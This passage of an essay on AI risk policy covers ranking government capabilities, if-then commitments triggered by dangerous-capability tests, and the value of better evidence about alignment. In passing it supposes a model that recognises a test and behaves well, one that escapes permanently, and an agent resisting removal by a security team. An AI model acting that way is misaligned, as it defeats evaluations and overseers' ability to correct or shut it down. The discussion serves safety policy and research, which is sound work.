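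Mengesha and colleagues then compare several rules for choosing which abilities a government should build. A *no-regret* rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while *tail insurance* favours those needed only in the worst cases. In a small trial, most rules ranked the abilities similarly, and the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries came near the top. If this result holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on p or on how cautious to be.

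The exception matters for existential risk. When the researchers counted only abilities that would stop a crisis outright, general coordination fell to the bottom and the ability to contain AI systems already in use rose to the top. The trial covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one, so the rankings are weak evidence. But they illustrate how measures that help a little in every future can differ from those that would matter most in a catastrophe.

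### Commitments triggered by test results

People who disagree about how likely an event is can sometimes agree on what to do if it happens. In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government promises a specific response if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. OpenAI's "Critical" rating works roughly like this, since a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. People who think a dangerous result is unlikely can accept the promise because they don't expect to have to keep it, and those who think it likely get a response prepared in advance.

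Tying a commitment to a trigger reduces the need to forecast when a danger will arrive, but someone still has to choose the trigger. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies publish different thresholds, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that competition gives companies a reason to break their promises. A commitment that depends on how a model tends to behave could also fail to trigger if the model recognises a test and behaves well. Commitments about hacking ability are somewhat more reliable, because taking over a network clearly demonstrates the ability.

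A company also has to respond early enough. If it waits for proof that a model can escape permanently, that proof may come only when the model escapes. Triggering the response at a much lower level of capability will cause more false alarms, which matter more if the promised response is expensive.

Governments may restrict AI models without an agreed trigger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on sale.

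### Paying for better evidence

Knowing whether the risk is 0.25% or 20% can be worth a lot, even to someone who would not pay for an expensive precaution today. In the earlier example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the average risk is 10%. The $10 trillion precaution, which removes 1% of the risk, is worth buying only if the risk is at least 12.5%, so it isn't worth buying at the average. If alignment is hard, however, the precaution would be worth $15.8 trillion, a net gain of $5.8 trillion.

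With a perfect test for which case we were in, we could buy the precaution only when it was worth the money. There is a 50% chance that the test would reveal the hard case, so it would be worth up to $2.9 trillion. No real test is perfect, and waiting for the results may have drawbacks. But safety research could be worth far less than this and still justify spending much more than anyone has proposed for a single experiment.

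Evidence is useful to someone making a decision only if it could change that decision. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends putting less effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive and more into questions such as whether alignment will be easy. Carlsmith's first two steps are already likely, so seeing a model solve another cyber range would barely change their probability. It would be more useful to find out whether changes in training still prevent unauthorised attacks when a model cannot tell that it is being tested, and whether a capable security team can remove an agent that is trying to stay.
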